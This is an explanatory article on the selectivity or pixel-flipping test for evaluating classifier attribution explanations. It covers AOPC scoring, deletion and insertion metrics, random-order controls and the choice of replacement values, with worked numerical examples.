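# The selectivity test for attribution explanations: removing the most relevant inputs and measuring the fall in classifier confidence

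## What the selectivity test is for

The selectivity test is a way to judge explanations of a classifier's decisions. A classifier is a trained model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into classes. An attribution explanation gives each part of one input a score for how much it mattered to one decision. The tester removes the parts one at a time, starting with the highest-scored, and records the classifier's output after each removal. If the scores identified what the classifier relied on, its confidence in the class should fall fast. Many papers on images call this test pixel-flipping.

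Researchers mostly use the selectivity test to compare explanation methods. They run two methods on the same classifier and the same inputs, and prefer the one whose ranking makes the classifier's confidence fall sooner.

### Outputs and attributions

An image classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand numbers for every image. These are the raw class scores, or logits. Write $S_c$ for the score of class $c$. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

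$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}$$

A class's probability can change while its score stays the same. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, the first has a probability of 0.88. If a change to the image lowers the second score to 1 and leaves the first at 5, the first class's probability rises to 0.98. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, encountered this problem when they searched for artificial images that would maximise a given class. They used the raw score because a search on the probability can succeed merely by lowering the other classes' scores. In this literature, "confidence" may mean either the score or the probability.

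An attribution divides one such output among the input features. For a model $F$, an input $x$ with $n$ features and a reference input $x'$, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The reference input represents the absence of the features, and for photographs it is often a black image. Colouring each pixel by its contribution turns the list into a heatmap, also called a relevance map.

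The features can be quantities other than pixels. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of a small network that predicts a sample of concrete will be weak. Low cement content and below-average age count towards that prediction, and a high quantity of blast furnace slag counts against it. Scores can therefore be positive or negative, though some methods discard the sign.

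### The methods that recur

Gradient saliency, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied to image networks, is the simplest of these methods. It takes the absolute value of the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in that pixel. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) point out in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that, for a car detector, this shows what would make the image more or less of a car, rather than what makes it a car. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example of the problem. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though $x$ alone brought the output from 0 to 1.

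Their own method, integrated gradients, repairs this by walking in a straight line from the reference to the input and adding up the derivatives on the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with the reference at 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The path has length 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, which is the full change in $F$. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.

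Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts with the network's output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, giving each lower neuron a share based on how much it contributed to the layer above. In the basic scheme, the total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores again sum to the output. LRP has many variants, called rules, which differ, for instance, in how they handle negative contributions.

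Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of an image to find out which ones mattered to the classifier. Usually, each patch is covered on its own, scored by the fall in the output, and uncovered before the next is tested. The selectivity test is similar, but it leaves the earlier patches removed.

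Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are features. A feature's score is the change in the model's output when the feature joins a set of other features, averaged with fixed weights over all possible sets. An image has far too many sets to evaluate them all, so software samples them.

Grad-CAM uses the activations of a late convolutional layer in an image network, which form many small grids. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, adds the weighted grids together, keeps the positive part and stretches the result over the image. Because the grids are small, the stretched heatmaps show only coarse blobs.

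### Faithful and plausible

Attribution methods often rank the features differently for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues that covered six methods and four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

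Some of this disagreement isn't due to error. Suppose the model computes $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the reference is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because $x_1$ is smaller all along the path from the reference to the input. Shapley values give each feature half the credit because neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

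There is generally no known correct explanation to check a heatmap against, because the expert who wrote one would already have to understand how the network decides, as Samek and colleagues note in their 2020 review. People are therefore tempted to judge the heatmap by whether it makes sense to them.

Judging a heatmap by whether it looks right fails in the cases where an explanation would be most useful. Montavon and colleagues describe a finding by Lapuschkin and colleagues about two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. One, a deep network, relied on the contour of the horse. The other, an older type of model, relied mostly on a copyright tag that appeared on many of the horse photographs. A correct heatmap for the second classifier highlights the tag and so looks wrong, while an incorrect one that highlighted the horse would look right and hide the classifier's reliance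 on the tag.

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, and plausible if it looks sensible to a person. The selectivity test is meant to measure faithfulness without relying on people's judgment of the heatmap.

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with three heatmaps of a handwritten 3. The first is random noise, the second is a mask that covers exactly the digit, and the third marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. The mask does not explain the decision, even though it looks sensible, because the inked pixels of a 3 are not enough to tell it from an 8 or a 9.

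We like the third heatmap because we know how a 3 differs from an 8. That is still a human intuition, though a better one, and the classifier might work in some other way. An experiment by Bach and colleagues gives evidence that it does use the blank pixels. They took LRP scores for images of threes and altered only high-scoring pixels that lay outside the digit. The prediction for "3" fell fast, and the threes turned into eights. Grading those heatmaps against the outline of the digit would have penalized them for correctly marking blank pixels as relevant.

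The same goes for boxes that people draw around objects in photographs. Bach and colleagues mention that sky can be evidence for an aeroplane and bottles for a dining table, though both lie outside the box around the object.

Faithfulness is also different from readability. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues used the compressed file size of a heatmap as a rough measure of how much a viewer has to take in. For VGG-16, a standard image network, occlusion heatmaps averaged about 700 bytes and integrated gradients heatmaps about 5,800. The selectivity test doesn't measure readability, so a heatmap can score well on it and still be very hard to read.

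### From pixel-flipping to selectivity

The 2015 paper that introduced LRP also introduced pixel-flipping. Bach and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from −1 for white to 1 for black. Nearly all pixels have one of these two values, so they removed a pixel's information by multiplying its value by −1. The prediction for the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but only slowly when they began with pixels whose scores were closest to zero, as should happen with a good explanation.

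Bach and colleagues called the analysis semi-quantitative, offered pixel flipping only as a starting point, and wrote that it was not clear how to evaluate a heatmap beyond visual assessment. They also saw that photographs would be harder to test, because pixels in a photograph have no opposite value to flip to, and covering a region with grey doesn't hide objects that are already grey, such as a road.

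Samek and colleagues extended the test to photographs later that year. In their version, region perturbation, the tester uses the heatmap only to rank locations and may alter each location in any way that destroys information. They replaced small square blocks with random values and compared LRP, gradient saliency and deconvolution on three collections of photographs, with a random order as the baseline. LRP performed best on all three.

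The five people who wrote that comparison had also all co-written the paper that introduced LRP. They argue that the test has no built-in preference for LRP, because it assumes only that a good heatmap ranks regions by relevance, and this assumption does not depend on LRP's rule for conserving total relevance. That seems right in principle, but the argument does not cover the practical settings they also chose, such as the size of the blocks and what to fill them with.

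Montavon and colleagues introduced the name in a 2017 tutorial, where they list selectivity as a desirable property of explanations. An explanation should assign relevance to the variables with the strongest impact on the output. They measure selectivity by pixel-flipping, with the area under the falling curve as the score.

The selectivity test complements a second property, continuity, which requires that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical explanations. For a model that outputs the larger of two numbers, gradient saliency gives all the credit to the larger one. When the two are almost equal, a tiny change can move all the credit from one to the other while barely changing the output. The selectivity test would miss this because it evaluates each input's explanation separately. Continuity is also insufficient on its own, since a method that returned the same heatmap for every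 image would satisfy it perfectly.

The tutorial also recommends pixel-flipping for choosing among LRP rules when the standard ones give poor results. This is reasonable, but a method tuned on the test tends to do well on it, so a later comparison is fair only if the other methods had the same chance to be tuned.

Several closely related tests have other names. Deletion is the same procedure, in which the tester removes the top-ranked pixels first and measures the area under the curve. Researchers usually pair it with insertion, which starts from an emptied image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. Comprehensiveness, a term from work on text, is the fall in the predicted probability after the tester removes the words that the explanation selected.

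### Out-of-distribution inputs

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. Training adjusts the model until its outputs are right on the training data, and they may also be right on similar data. It constrains other outputs little, so those may be unreliable. A photograph with forty black squares punched in it can easily be out-of-distribution, and in a selectivity test the classifier's output may then fall for a reason unrelated to the explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues object that scores may drop because nothing like the altered image occurred in training. They worry less about linear and logistic models, where removing one feature causes no strange interactions. Montavon and colleagues advise testers to keep altered images as close as possible to the data manifold, the region of input space where realistic images lie. Whether an image is out-of-distribution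 depends on the particular model, and the image need not look damaged. Samek and colleagues took a classifier trained on one collection of scene photographs and tested it on ordinary pictures from another. Gradient saliency then did worse than a random order, which they attributed to the change of collection. Conversely, a damaged image can be similar to the training data. Simonyan and colleagues routinely blanked out random parts of their training images, so a network trained that way has already been trained on pictures with holes in them.

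## Running the test, from ranking to score

Montavon and colleagues print the selectivity test as a short loop of three steps, which the tester repeats until every feature is gone:

1. Record the classifier's current output for the explained class.
2. Find the feature with the highest relevance among those that remain.
3. Remove it, and leave it out from then on.

The removal curve plots the recorded outputs against the number of removals, and the area under it is the selectivity score. A lower score is better. Testers usually average the score over many inputs. In the tutorial's illustration, the input is a handwritten digit, each feature is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, and removing a patch means painting it black. The output fell faster with a variant of LRP than with a gradient-based heatmap, but this example uses a single digit and only illustrates the procedure.

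### When to rank the features

The loop does not make clear whether the tester should recompute the heatmap after each removal. Montavon and colleagues write the relevance in step 2 as $R_i(x)$, the relevance of feature $i$ for the input $x$, and step 3 changes $x$. Read literally, this means computing a new heatmap every time, but a looser reading allows the tester to use the order from the intact input's heatmap throughout.

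Ranking the features once tests the heatmap that a user would see, while ranking them again at each step tests a long series of heatmaps, nearly all of them made for damaged images rather than the original. The two procedures agree if the model only adds up contributions from its features, because removing one feature then doesn't change the others' contributions. They can differ if features interact.

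Papers that spell out this step rank the features once. Samek and colleagues fixed the order before altering any features in their 2015 comparison, and the pseudocode in their 2020 review sorts the features before the loop. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) ranks all the pixels and then alters the one with the $k$-th highest score at step $k$. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) also defines the curve from a sorted list.

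Quantus, a common Python library of metrics for explanations, also uses a single heatmap throughout the test. Its Selectivity class implements the tutorial's test with a scoring function that receives the attributions as a finished array and ignores any further arguments, so it cannot make a new heatmap partway through. Some other metrics in Quantus do explain the input again during the evaluation. The documentation gives MaxSensitivity, a robustness metric, as an example.

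### The procedure in symbols

Samek and colleagues wrote the test formally for photographs. A heatmap supplies an ordered list of $L$ locations $(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L)$, with the highest-scored location at the front. A perturbation function $g(x, r)$ returns the image $x$ with the information at location $r$ destroyed. Starting from the intact image $x^{(0)} = x$, the tester applies it over and over:

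$$x^{(k)} = g(x^{(k-1)}, r_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, L$$

Each step alters the image that the previous step produced, so the damage accumulates. Samek and colleagues call this order most relevant first, or MoRF. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output for the explained class, and the angle brackets denote the average over all test images. For a single image, AOPC equals the original output minus the mean height of the removal curve. Ranking methods from highest to lowest AOPC therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest mean height, if the tester runs every method on the same images for the same number of steps.

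The list need not cover the whole image. Samek and colleagues stopped early because they cared only about how a heatmap orders the highly relevant regions. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that testers typically run through every pixel, but some studies stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. AOPC is an average over steps, so its value changes with the number of steps, $L$, and readers need to know where the tester stopped to interpret it.

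The definition also assumes that no two locations have the same score. Grad-CAM heatmaps can easily violate this, because the method discards negative values and may leave large areas at exactly zero. The order within these areas then depends on the sorting routine. Shuffling tied locations at random is safer because it avoids a systematic order, such as always removing the top of the picture first.

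### Four features by hand

Suppose a model computes the score

$$f(x) = 5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 - x_4$$

and all four inputs are 1, so that the output is 8. Removing a feature sets it to 0. A correct attribution is 5, 3, 1 and −1, because the output falls by these amounts when the features go.

Removing the features in most-relevant-first order lowers the output to 3 after $x_1$, 0 after $x_2$ and −1 after $x_3$. The last feature counted against the class, so removing it raises the output to 0. The mean of the five values is 2.0, so AOPC is 8 − 2.0 = 6.0.

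| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Mean | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 8, 3, 0, −1, 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Same, but $x_2$ before $x_1$ | 8, 5, 0, −1, 0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Random (average over all orders) | 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Least relevant first | 8, 9, 8, 5, 0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

An explanation that swaps the top two features scores 2.4. One that ranks the top two correctly but swaps $x_3$ with $x_4$ has the curve 8, 3, 0, 1, 0 and also scores 2.4. In an additive model with $n$ features, swapping two neighbours anywhere in the correct ranking raises the mean by the difference between their contributions, divided by $n+1$. Here the difference is 2 in both cases, so each swap raises the mean by 2/5 = 0.4.

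The test also does not measure whether the scores are the right size. An explanation that assigned 100, 3, 1 and −1 would badly misstate the importance of $x_1$ and still get the best possible result, because it ranks the inputs correctly.

Even in this small example, the score depends on how the tester calculates the area. The loop in the tutorial records the output before each removal and stops when every feature is gone, so it never records the output for the emptied input. Its values are 8, 3, 0 and −1, with a mean of 2.5. The pseudocode in the 2020 review records the output after each removal, which leaves out the intact input and gives a mean of 0.5. The trapezoid rule, applied to all five values with the fraction of removed features on the horizontal axis, gives 1.5.

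These conventions cannot change which of two complete rankings scores better, because all complete curves for an input begin and end at the same values. If the tester stops early, the curves end at different values, and the choice of convention could in principle change which ranking scores better when the results are close. The conventions also make it risky to compare scores from different papers.

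### Starting from the least relevant feature

The tester can also remove features starting from the bottom of the ranking. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) treats this order, called least relevant first (LeRF), as the standard counterpart to most relevant first. A good explanation should keep the output high for as long as possible in this order, so a larger area under the curve is better. In the example, the output rises to 9 at the first step because that step removes the feature that counted against the class.

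For an additive model, the second order provides no new information. Let $c_i$ be the amount that the output loses when the tester removes the feature at rank $i$. After $k$ removals from the top, the output is

$$M_k = f(x) - (c_1 + \dots + c_k)$$

Now start from the bottom and remove the other $n-k$ features instead:

$$B_{n-k} = f(x) - (c_{k+1} + \dots + c_n)$$

Between them, these two sets contain every feature once. Adding the equations therefore gives

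$$M_k + B_{n-k} = f(x) + f(\varnothing)$$

where $f(\varnothing)$ is the output for the emptied input. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the explanation. Whoever has one curve can turn it upside down and read it backwards to get the other. In the example the constant is 8, and subtracting 0, −1, 0, 3 and 8 from it yields 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0. The two means, 2.0 and 6.0, also add up to 8.

The gap between the two means therefore ranks explanations of an additive model in the same order as either mean alone. The identity fails when features interact, and the second curve can then provide information that the first does not.

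### Deletion and insertion

Many papers on images use two scores, deletion and insertion, from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Petsiuk and colleagues proposed them to evaluate the heatmaps from their explanation method, also called RISE. The method repeatedly covers random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the classifier's average output when that pixel is visible.

Deletion is the selectivity test with the class probability as the output. The published pseudocode takes a finished heatmap and sets a fixed number of image pixels to zero at each step. Insertion restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better.

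A tester who has run both removal orders to the end does not need to run insertion separately, because restoring the top $k$ features of an emptied input produces the same input as removing the other $n-k$ features from the intact one. In the four-feature example, restoring features from the top gives 0, 5, 8, 9 and 8, which is the least-relevant-first curve read from right to left. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) states this equality for image tests that run through all the steps. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024), which removed and restored words in film reviews, makes the same observation.

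The equality requires the same replacement value in both tests, but Petsiuk and colleagues used different ones. They deleted pixels by setting them to zero but started insertion from a blurred copy of the photograph, partly because pixels restored to a blank image can form misleading shapes. For example, the classifier may label an oval region as a balloon. Their insertion curve is therefore not the reverse of any removal curve made by setting pixels to zero.

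*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), by contrast, fills missing pixels with the average colour of each channel in both tests. Its insertion score is therefore the same as a least-relevant-first score, as long as the curve runs over all pixels. The paper reports insertion areas of 64.9 and 66.3 for its own method on two image networks, the best in its comparison, with 95% confidence intervals.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One of them, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image. These are the scores for VGG-16 and for ResNet-50, another standard image network:

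| Method | ResNet-50 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | VGG-16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |

The methods rank in the same order in all four columns. But the deletion scores are close. For VGG-16, RISE and LIME differ by only 0.0034, while the standard deviation of RISE's score over three runs was 0.0025. The insertion scores separate RISE from the other methods more clearly.

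Other researchers trust insertion less. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) both prefer deletion, arguing that it examines the classifier near the original image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image such as a black one. This is true of the early steps, but a complete deletion curve also ends at the emptied image, so the argument relies on the early steps dominating the score, which *Look at the Variance!* says they do. Each paper also introduces its own explanation method, which RISE outperformed on insertion.

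One reason for the difference, according to *Making Sense of Dependence*, is that sharp heatmaps do well on deletion, while spread-out heatmaps do well on insertion because they restore more secondary evidence early. The paper's method divides the image into a grid, and a coarser grid improved its insertion score on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Tuning such a setting for one score is likely to worsen the other, so a fair comparison reports both.

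### The random-order control

A removal curve will usually fall regardless of the explanation, because the tester is destroying the input. To measure how much of the fall is due to the ranking, the tester repeats the run, removing the features in random order.

In the additive example, each feature has been removed with probability $k/4$ after $k$ random removals, so the average output falls in a straight line: 8, 6, 4, 2, 0. The mean is 4.0, halfway between the scores for the correct order and its reverse. Averaging matters because one of the 24 possible orders is the correct one, which scores 2.0. A tester who draws a single random order could get that one and conclude that the explanation is no better than chance.

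*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) compared the highest-first, random and lowest-first orders. The highest-first order lowered the prediction score fastest on average over the test set. This checks whether the ranking carries information, so it is sensible to do it before comparing methods with each other.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, used LRP heatmaps to measure how far an older type of image classifier, based on Fisher vectors, relied on the background of a picture. They first used the control to check that removing inputs in the LRP order lowered the prediction more than removing them in random orders. Besides the area, they counted how often the prediction changed sign at some point in the run. This count shows whether the removals overturned the decision, which a fall in the score alone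 does not show.

Established methods sometimes score below a random ranking. *Look at the Variance!* reports insertion scores on 2,000 ImageNet photographs for four networks and includes a random ranking for comparison. Occlusion scored below random on three of the four. One gap was tiny, 0.135 against 0.138, but the largest was 0.154 against 0.233. The gradient multiplied by the input also scored below random on three networks. RISE scored far above random on all four, between 0.439 and 0.546. Without the random ranking, a reader could see that occlusion was weak, but not that it did worse than random on some networks.

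### The experiment that established the test

The comparison by Samek and colleagues made the procedure a standard for photographs. They took 5,040 images each from two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places, and from ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition set. They used two existing networks without retraining them, one for both scene collections and one for ImageNet. For each image, they explained the class the network predicted and tracked the network's score for it, so the test needed no human labels.

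Samek and colleagues removed information by replacing squares of 9 by 9 pixels with uniform random noise. Each square covered 0.157% of the image and the squares did not overlap, so a run of 100 replaced 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process 10 times because the noise is random. They chose noise because they counted a region as relevant only if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information.

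LRP ranked first, deconvolution second, and gradient saliency, which Samek and colleagues call sensitivity analysis, last. They took LRP's settings from the earlier paper without tuning them. When they repeated the evaluation with dropout switched on, which randomly disables some of a network's units, the results were qualitatively the same.

Gradient saliency, at the bottom of this ranking, did worse than the random-order control on SUN397, but on MIT Places, with the same network, it began clearly above random. The other methods' lead over random was also much smaller on the scene collections than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues suggest that this is because cluttered scenes contain evidence for the class almost everywhere. Where most squares matter, even a perfect ranking can't gain much over a random one, so a small lead doesn't by itself mean a poor explanation.

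AOPC also depends on the classifier. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, Samek and colleagues computed AOPC at different stages of a network's training and found that it correlated with the network's performance. They suggest that AOPC might help to judge a network without labels. A comparison of explanation methods is therefore fair only if they all run on the same trained network. If method A has a higher AOPC on one network than method B has on another, that may only mean that the first network is better.

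### The cost in forward passes

Most of the computation in the test goes into forward passes, each of which is one run of the classifier on one input. Each image needs one pass for the intact input and one for every step of every repeat of every ordering. With 100 steps and 10 repeats, Samek and colleagues needed about 1,000 passes per image and ordering, or some 5 million for 5,040 images. They report that two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. If a configuration is one ordering on one collection, that comes to about 78 passes per second. They describe seven variants of the three methods. Running these and the random order on all three collections would take about 120 million passes, or 18 days on the same machine.

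The test takes one classifier pass per removal step. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so removing them one at a time takes 50,176 passes, and removing 224 at a time reduces this to 224 passes. Replacing pixels with a fixed value such as black also avoids the repeated runs that random noise requires, though the random-order control still has to be run with several orderings.

The test can take more or less computation than the explanation, depending on the explanation method. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masked images to produce one RISE heatmap for ResNet-50, which requires far more forward passes than a test with 224 steps. With LRP, the test takes longer than the explanation, because one heatmap takes only about three times as long as a forward pass, according to the 2020 review by Samek and colleagues.

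Recomputing the heatmap after every removal would require 504,000 heatmaps for 5,040 images and 100 steps. At that review's speeds for VGG-16 on a graphics processor, producing them would take about 41 minutes with LRP, 24 hours with integrated gradients and 58 hours with occlusion, not counting any repeats.

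## Choosing what replaces the removed features

An image classifier computes its output from a complete grid of pixel values, and no pixel value means "nothing here". A tester who removes a patch must therefore put other pixels in its place. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) writes this operation as

$$P = X \odot M + A \odot (1 - M)$$

where $X$ is the original image and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where it goes, and $A$ is an alternative image that supplies the new pixels. Blacking out a patch and blurring it differ only in the choice of $A$. The test measures what happens to the output as $X$ turns into $A$, so the result depends on $A$ as well as on the explanation.

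Blacking out parts of an image can greatly change what a classifier predicts. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were black. When they blacked out a random half of each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, in patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

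When Jain and colleagues covered image patches with black squares, the network changed its predictions quickly even if they removed the least relevant patches first. This suggests that the black squares themselves caused much of the change, an effect they call missingness bias.

### The usual replacements

Black is the simplest replacement. The argument for it is that inputs near zero are roughly neutral for a simple model. Jain and colleagues object that black is still arbitrary if only part of the image is black, or if the model has bias terms, which are constants added regardless of the input.

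The average colour of the training set is less extreme than black. Image software often standardises pixel values by subtracting the training set's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes the average colour zero. This causes some confusion when papers report "zero" as their replacement, because zero is black before standardisation and the average colour after it.

A constant colour can also add information. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a result in which removing pixels in random order did more damage than removing them in an orderly way, and suggests that the scattered holes formed a pattern that misled the model. If so, confidence can fall too fast in a random-order control, and a decent explanation may look no better than chance.

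Random noise, which Samek and colleagues used in their 2015 comparison, avoids committing to one colour, but it looks unlike anything in a photograph.

Blurring keeps the colours and coarse shapes, so the result stays closer to the original image, but it also removes less information. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, point out that a blurred feature is obscured but still present. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* still describes blurring as a good candidate, along with inpainting, which fills a hole with content that fits its surroundings.

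The tester can also fill the removed region with natural image content, chosen in one of two ways. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, call a replacement marginal if it ignores the rest of the picture, and conditional if it takes the rest into account. Suppose the tester removes a dog's head from a photograph. A marginal replacement could be the patch at the same position in a random training image, which might show part of a bus. A conditional replacement would be content that plausibly fits with the dog's body, usually a dog's head.

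Marginal replacements are easy to obtain, and they break the connection between the removed region and the rest. The resulting picture, however, contains contradictory evidence. Conditional replacements have a theoretical argument in their favour. Let $x_S$ be the visible features and $X_{\bar S}$ the removed ones. Then the probability of class $c$ given only the visible part is

$$p(c \mid x_S) = \int p(c \mid x_S, X_{\bar S})\; p(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; dX_{\bar S}$$

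The tester fills the removed region in every plausible way, weights each version by how likely it is, and averages the classifier's output. This gives the right answer if the classifier's probabilities are correct and the fills come from the true distribution. In practice, the tester uses an approximate generator and only a few fills per image, because each extra fill needs another pass through the classifier.

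Some inpainting methods need little computation. Telea's algorithm, available in the image library OpenCV, fills a hole from the pixels around it. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) used it for pixel-flipping to keep the classifier from behaving erratically on unrealistic images. Samek and colleagues also used a simple inpainting algorithm in their 2020 review, to avoid visible artefacts. Diffusion models need much more computation because they generate images by removing noise in many small steps, but they can paint realistic objects into a hole.

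### Leaving patches out altogether

Some models don't need a replacement. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. It relates the tokens to one another through attention, which works on any number of them, so the tester can leave out the tokens for the removed patches. The tester can't do this with a convolutional network, because it slides its filters across an unbroken grid.

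Jain and colleagues compared blacking out patches for ResNet-50 with dropping tokens for a small vision transformer. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, ResNet-50's predictions were largely unrelated to its original ones. The transformer's prediction often stayed the same after they removed large parts of the image, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the original one.

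They also ran a version of the selectivity test, in which they removed the top-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. They tested four explanations for each network: its own LIME explanation, one from a network with the same architecture but a different random initialization, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own explanation changed the predictions most often, followed by the one from the same architecture, and the other two had little effect.

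Jain and colleagues conclude that the black patches hid the differences between explanations. This is likely, but some of the explanations may also have been poor, because LIME itself uses blacked-out images to explain ResNet-50. Their data support this concern. When they changed the colour that LIME used for missing patches, ResNet-50's explanations agreed with one another barely more than random ones did.

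Training ResNet-50 on images with holes also helped, though the tester is then judging explanations of a different network. Dropping tokens requires no retraining, but it only works for models that can process an input with tokens missing.

### When the surroundings contain the evidence

Inpainting can undermine the test by putting back the evidence that the tester removed. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Back to the Baseline* with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves only by the snow in the background. A correct heatmap marks the snow, but when the tester removes some of it, the generator paints in more snow and the classifier's confidence barely falls. An incorrect heatmap marks the animal, and removing the animal also produces more snow. The test would then give the correct heatmap no credit for finding what the classifier uses.

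In a milder case from their appendix, one explanation selected scattered pixels and another selected a more structured region, but a diffusion model reconstructed much the same picture from both. The two explanations would therefore get similar deletion scores, even though they mark different pixels.

This is partly a disagreement about what relevance means. If it means the information a patch adds to the rest of the image, a small fall in the output is correct when the visible snow implies the hidden snow. But that small fall is misleading for a user who wants to know which pixels the classifier relied on.

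Afshar and colleagues avoided part of the problem in tissue images. They trained a diffusion model only on healthy lymph node tissue and used it to paint over the regions that a heatmap marked as evidence of a tumour. Because the model was not trained on tumours, it should not restore one. The method suits this task because healthy tissue is a natural replacement for a tumour. Photographs with a thousand possible classes have no comparable neutral content.

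They compared their replacement method with five simpler ones, using 100 tumour images and seven explanation methods from the Grad-CAM family and its relatives. The choice of replacement considerably changed how the explanation methods ranked. XGrad-CAM, for example, came second with the mean colour and sixth with black.

Afshar and colleagues report that their inpainting ranked five of the seven methods correctly (71%), while the best alternatives ranked three correctly. But they based the "correct" ranking on how well each heatmap overlapped with the tumour outlines in the dataset, which measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The five methods in the middle of that ranking are also nearly tied, with overlap scores between 0.6439 and 0.6482.

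In their results for the best explanation method, the average tumour probability over the removal curve was 0.53 when the removed regions were filled with generated healthy tissue and 0.37 when they were filled with the mean colour. Healthy tissue ought to be strong evidence against a tumour, so it should have lowered the probability more. Either the plain patches lowered the probability for some reason other than the loss of the tumour, or the generator left traces of the tumour behind. The test alone can't distinguish these two possibilities.

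### A reversal with two features

The choice of replacement can also reverse the verdict in a model with no interactions and no unusual behaviour on strange inputs. Take a linear model with two standardised features:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2, \qquad x = (1,\ 0.5)$$

The output is 3.5. If the tester replaces feature $i$'s value $x_i$ with $r$, the output falls by $w_i(x_i - r)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight. The mean is 0 after standardisation. Suppose black is −1, one standard deviation below the mean.

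| Replacement | Fall when $x_1$ goes | Fall when $x_2$ goes | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, $r = 0$ | 2.0 | 1.5 | $x_1$, then $x_2$ |
| Black, $r = -1$ | 4.0 | 4.5 | $x_2$, then $x_1$ |

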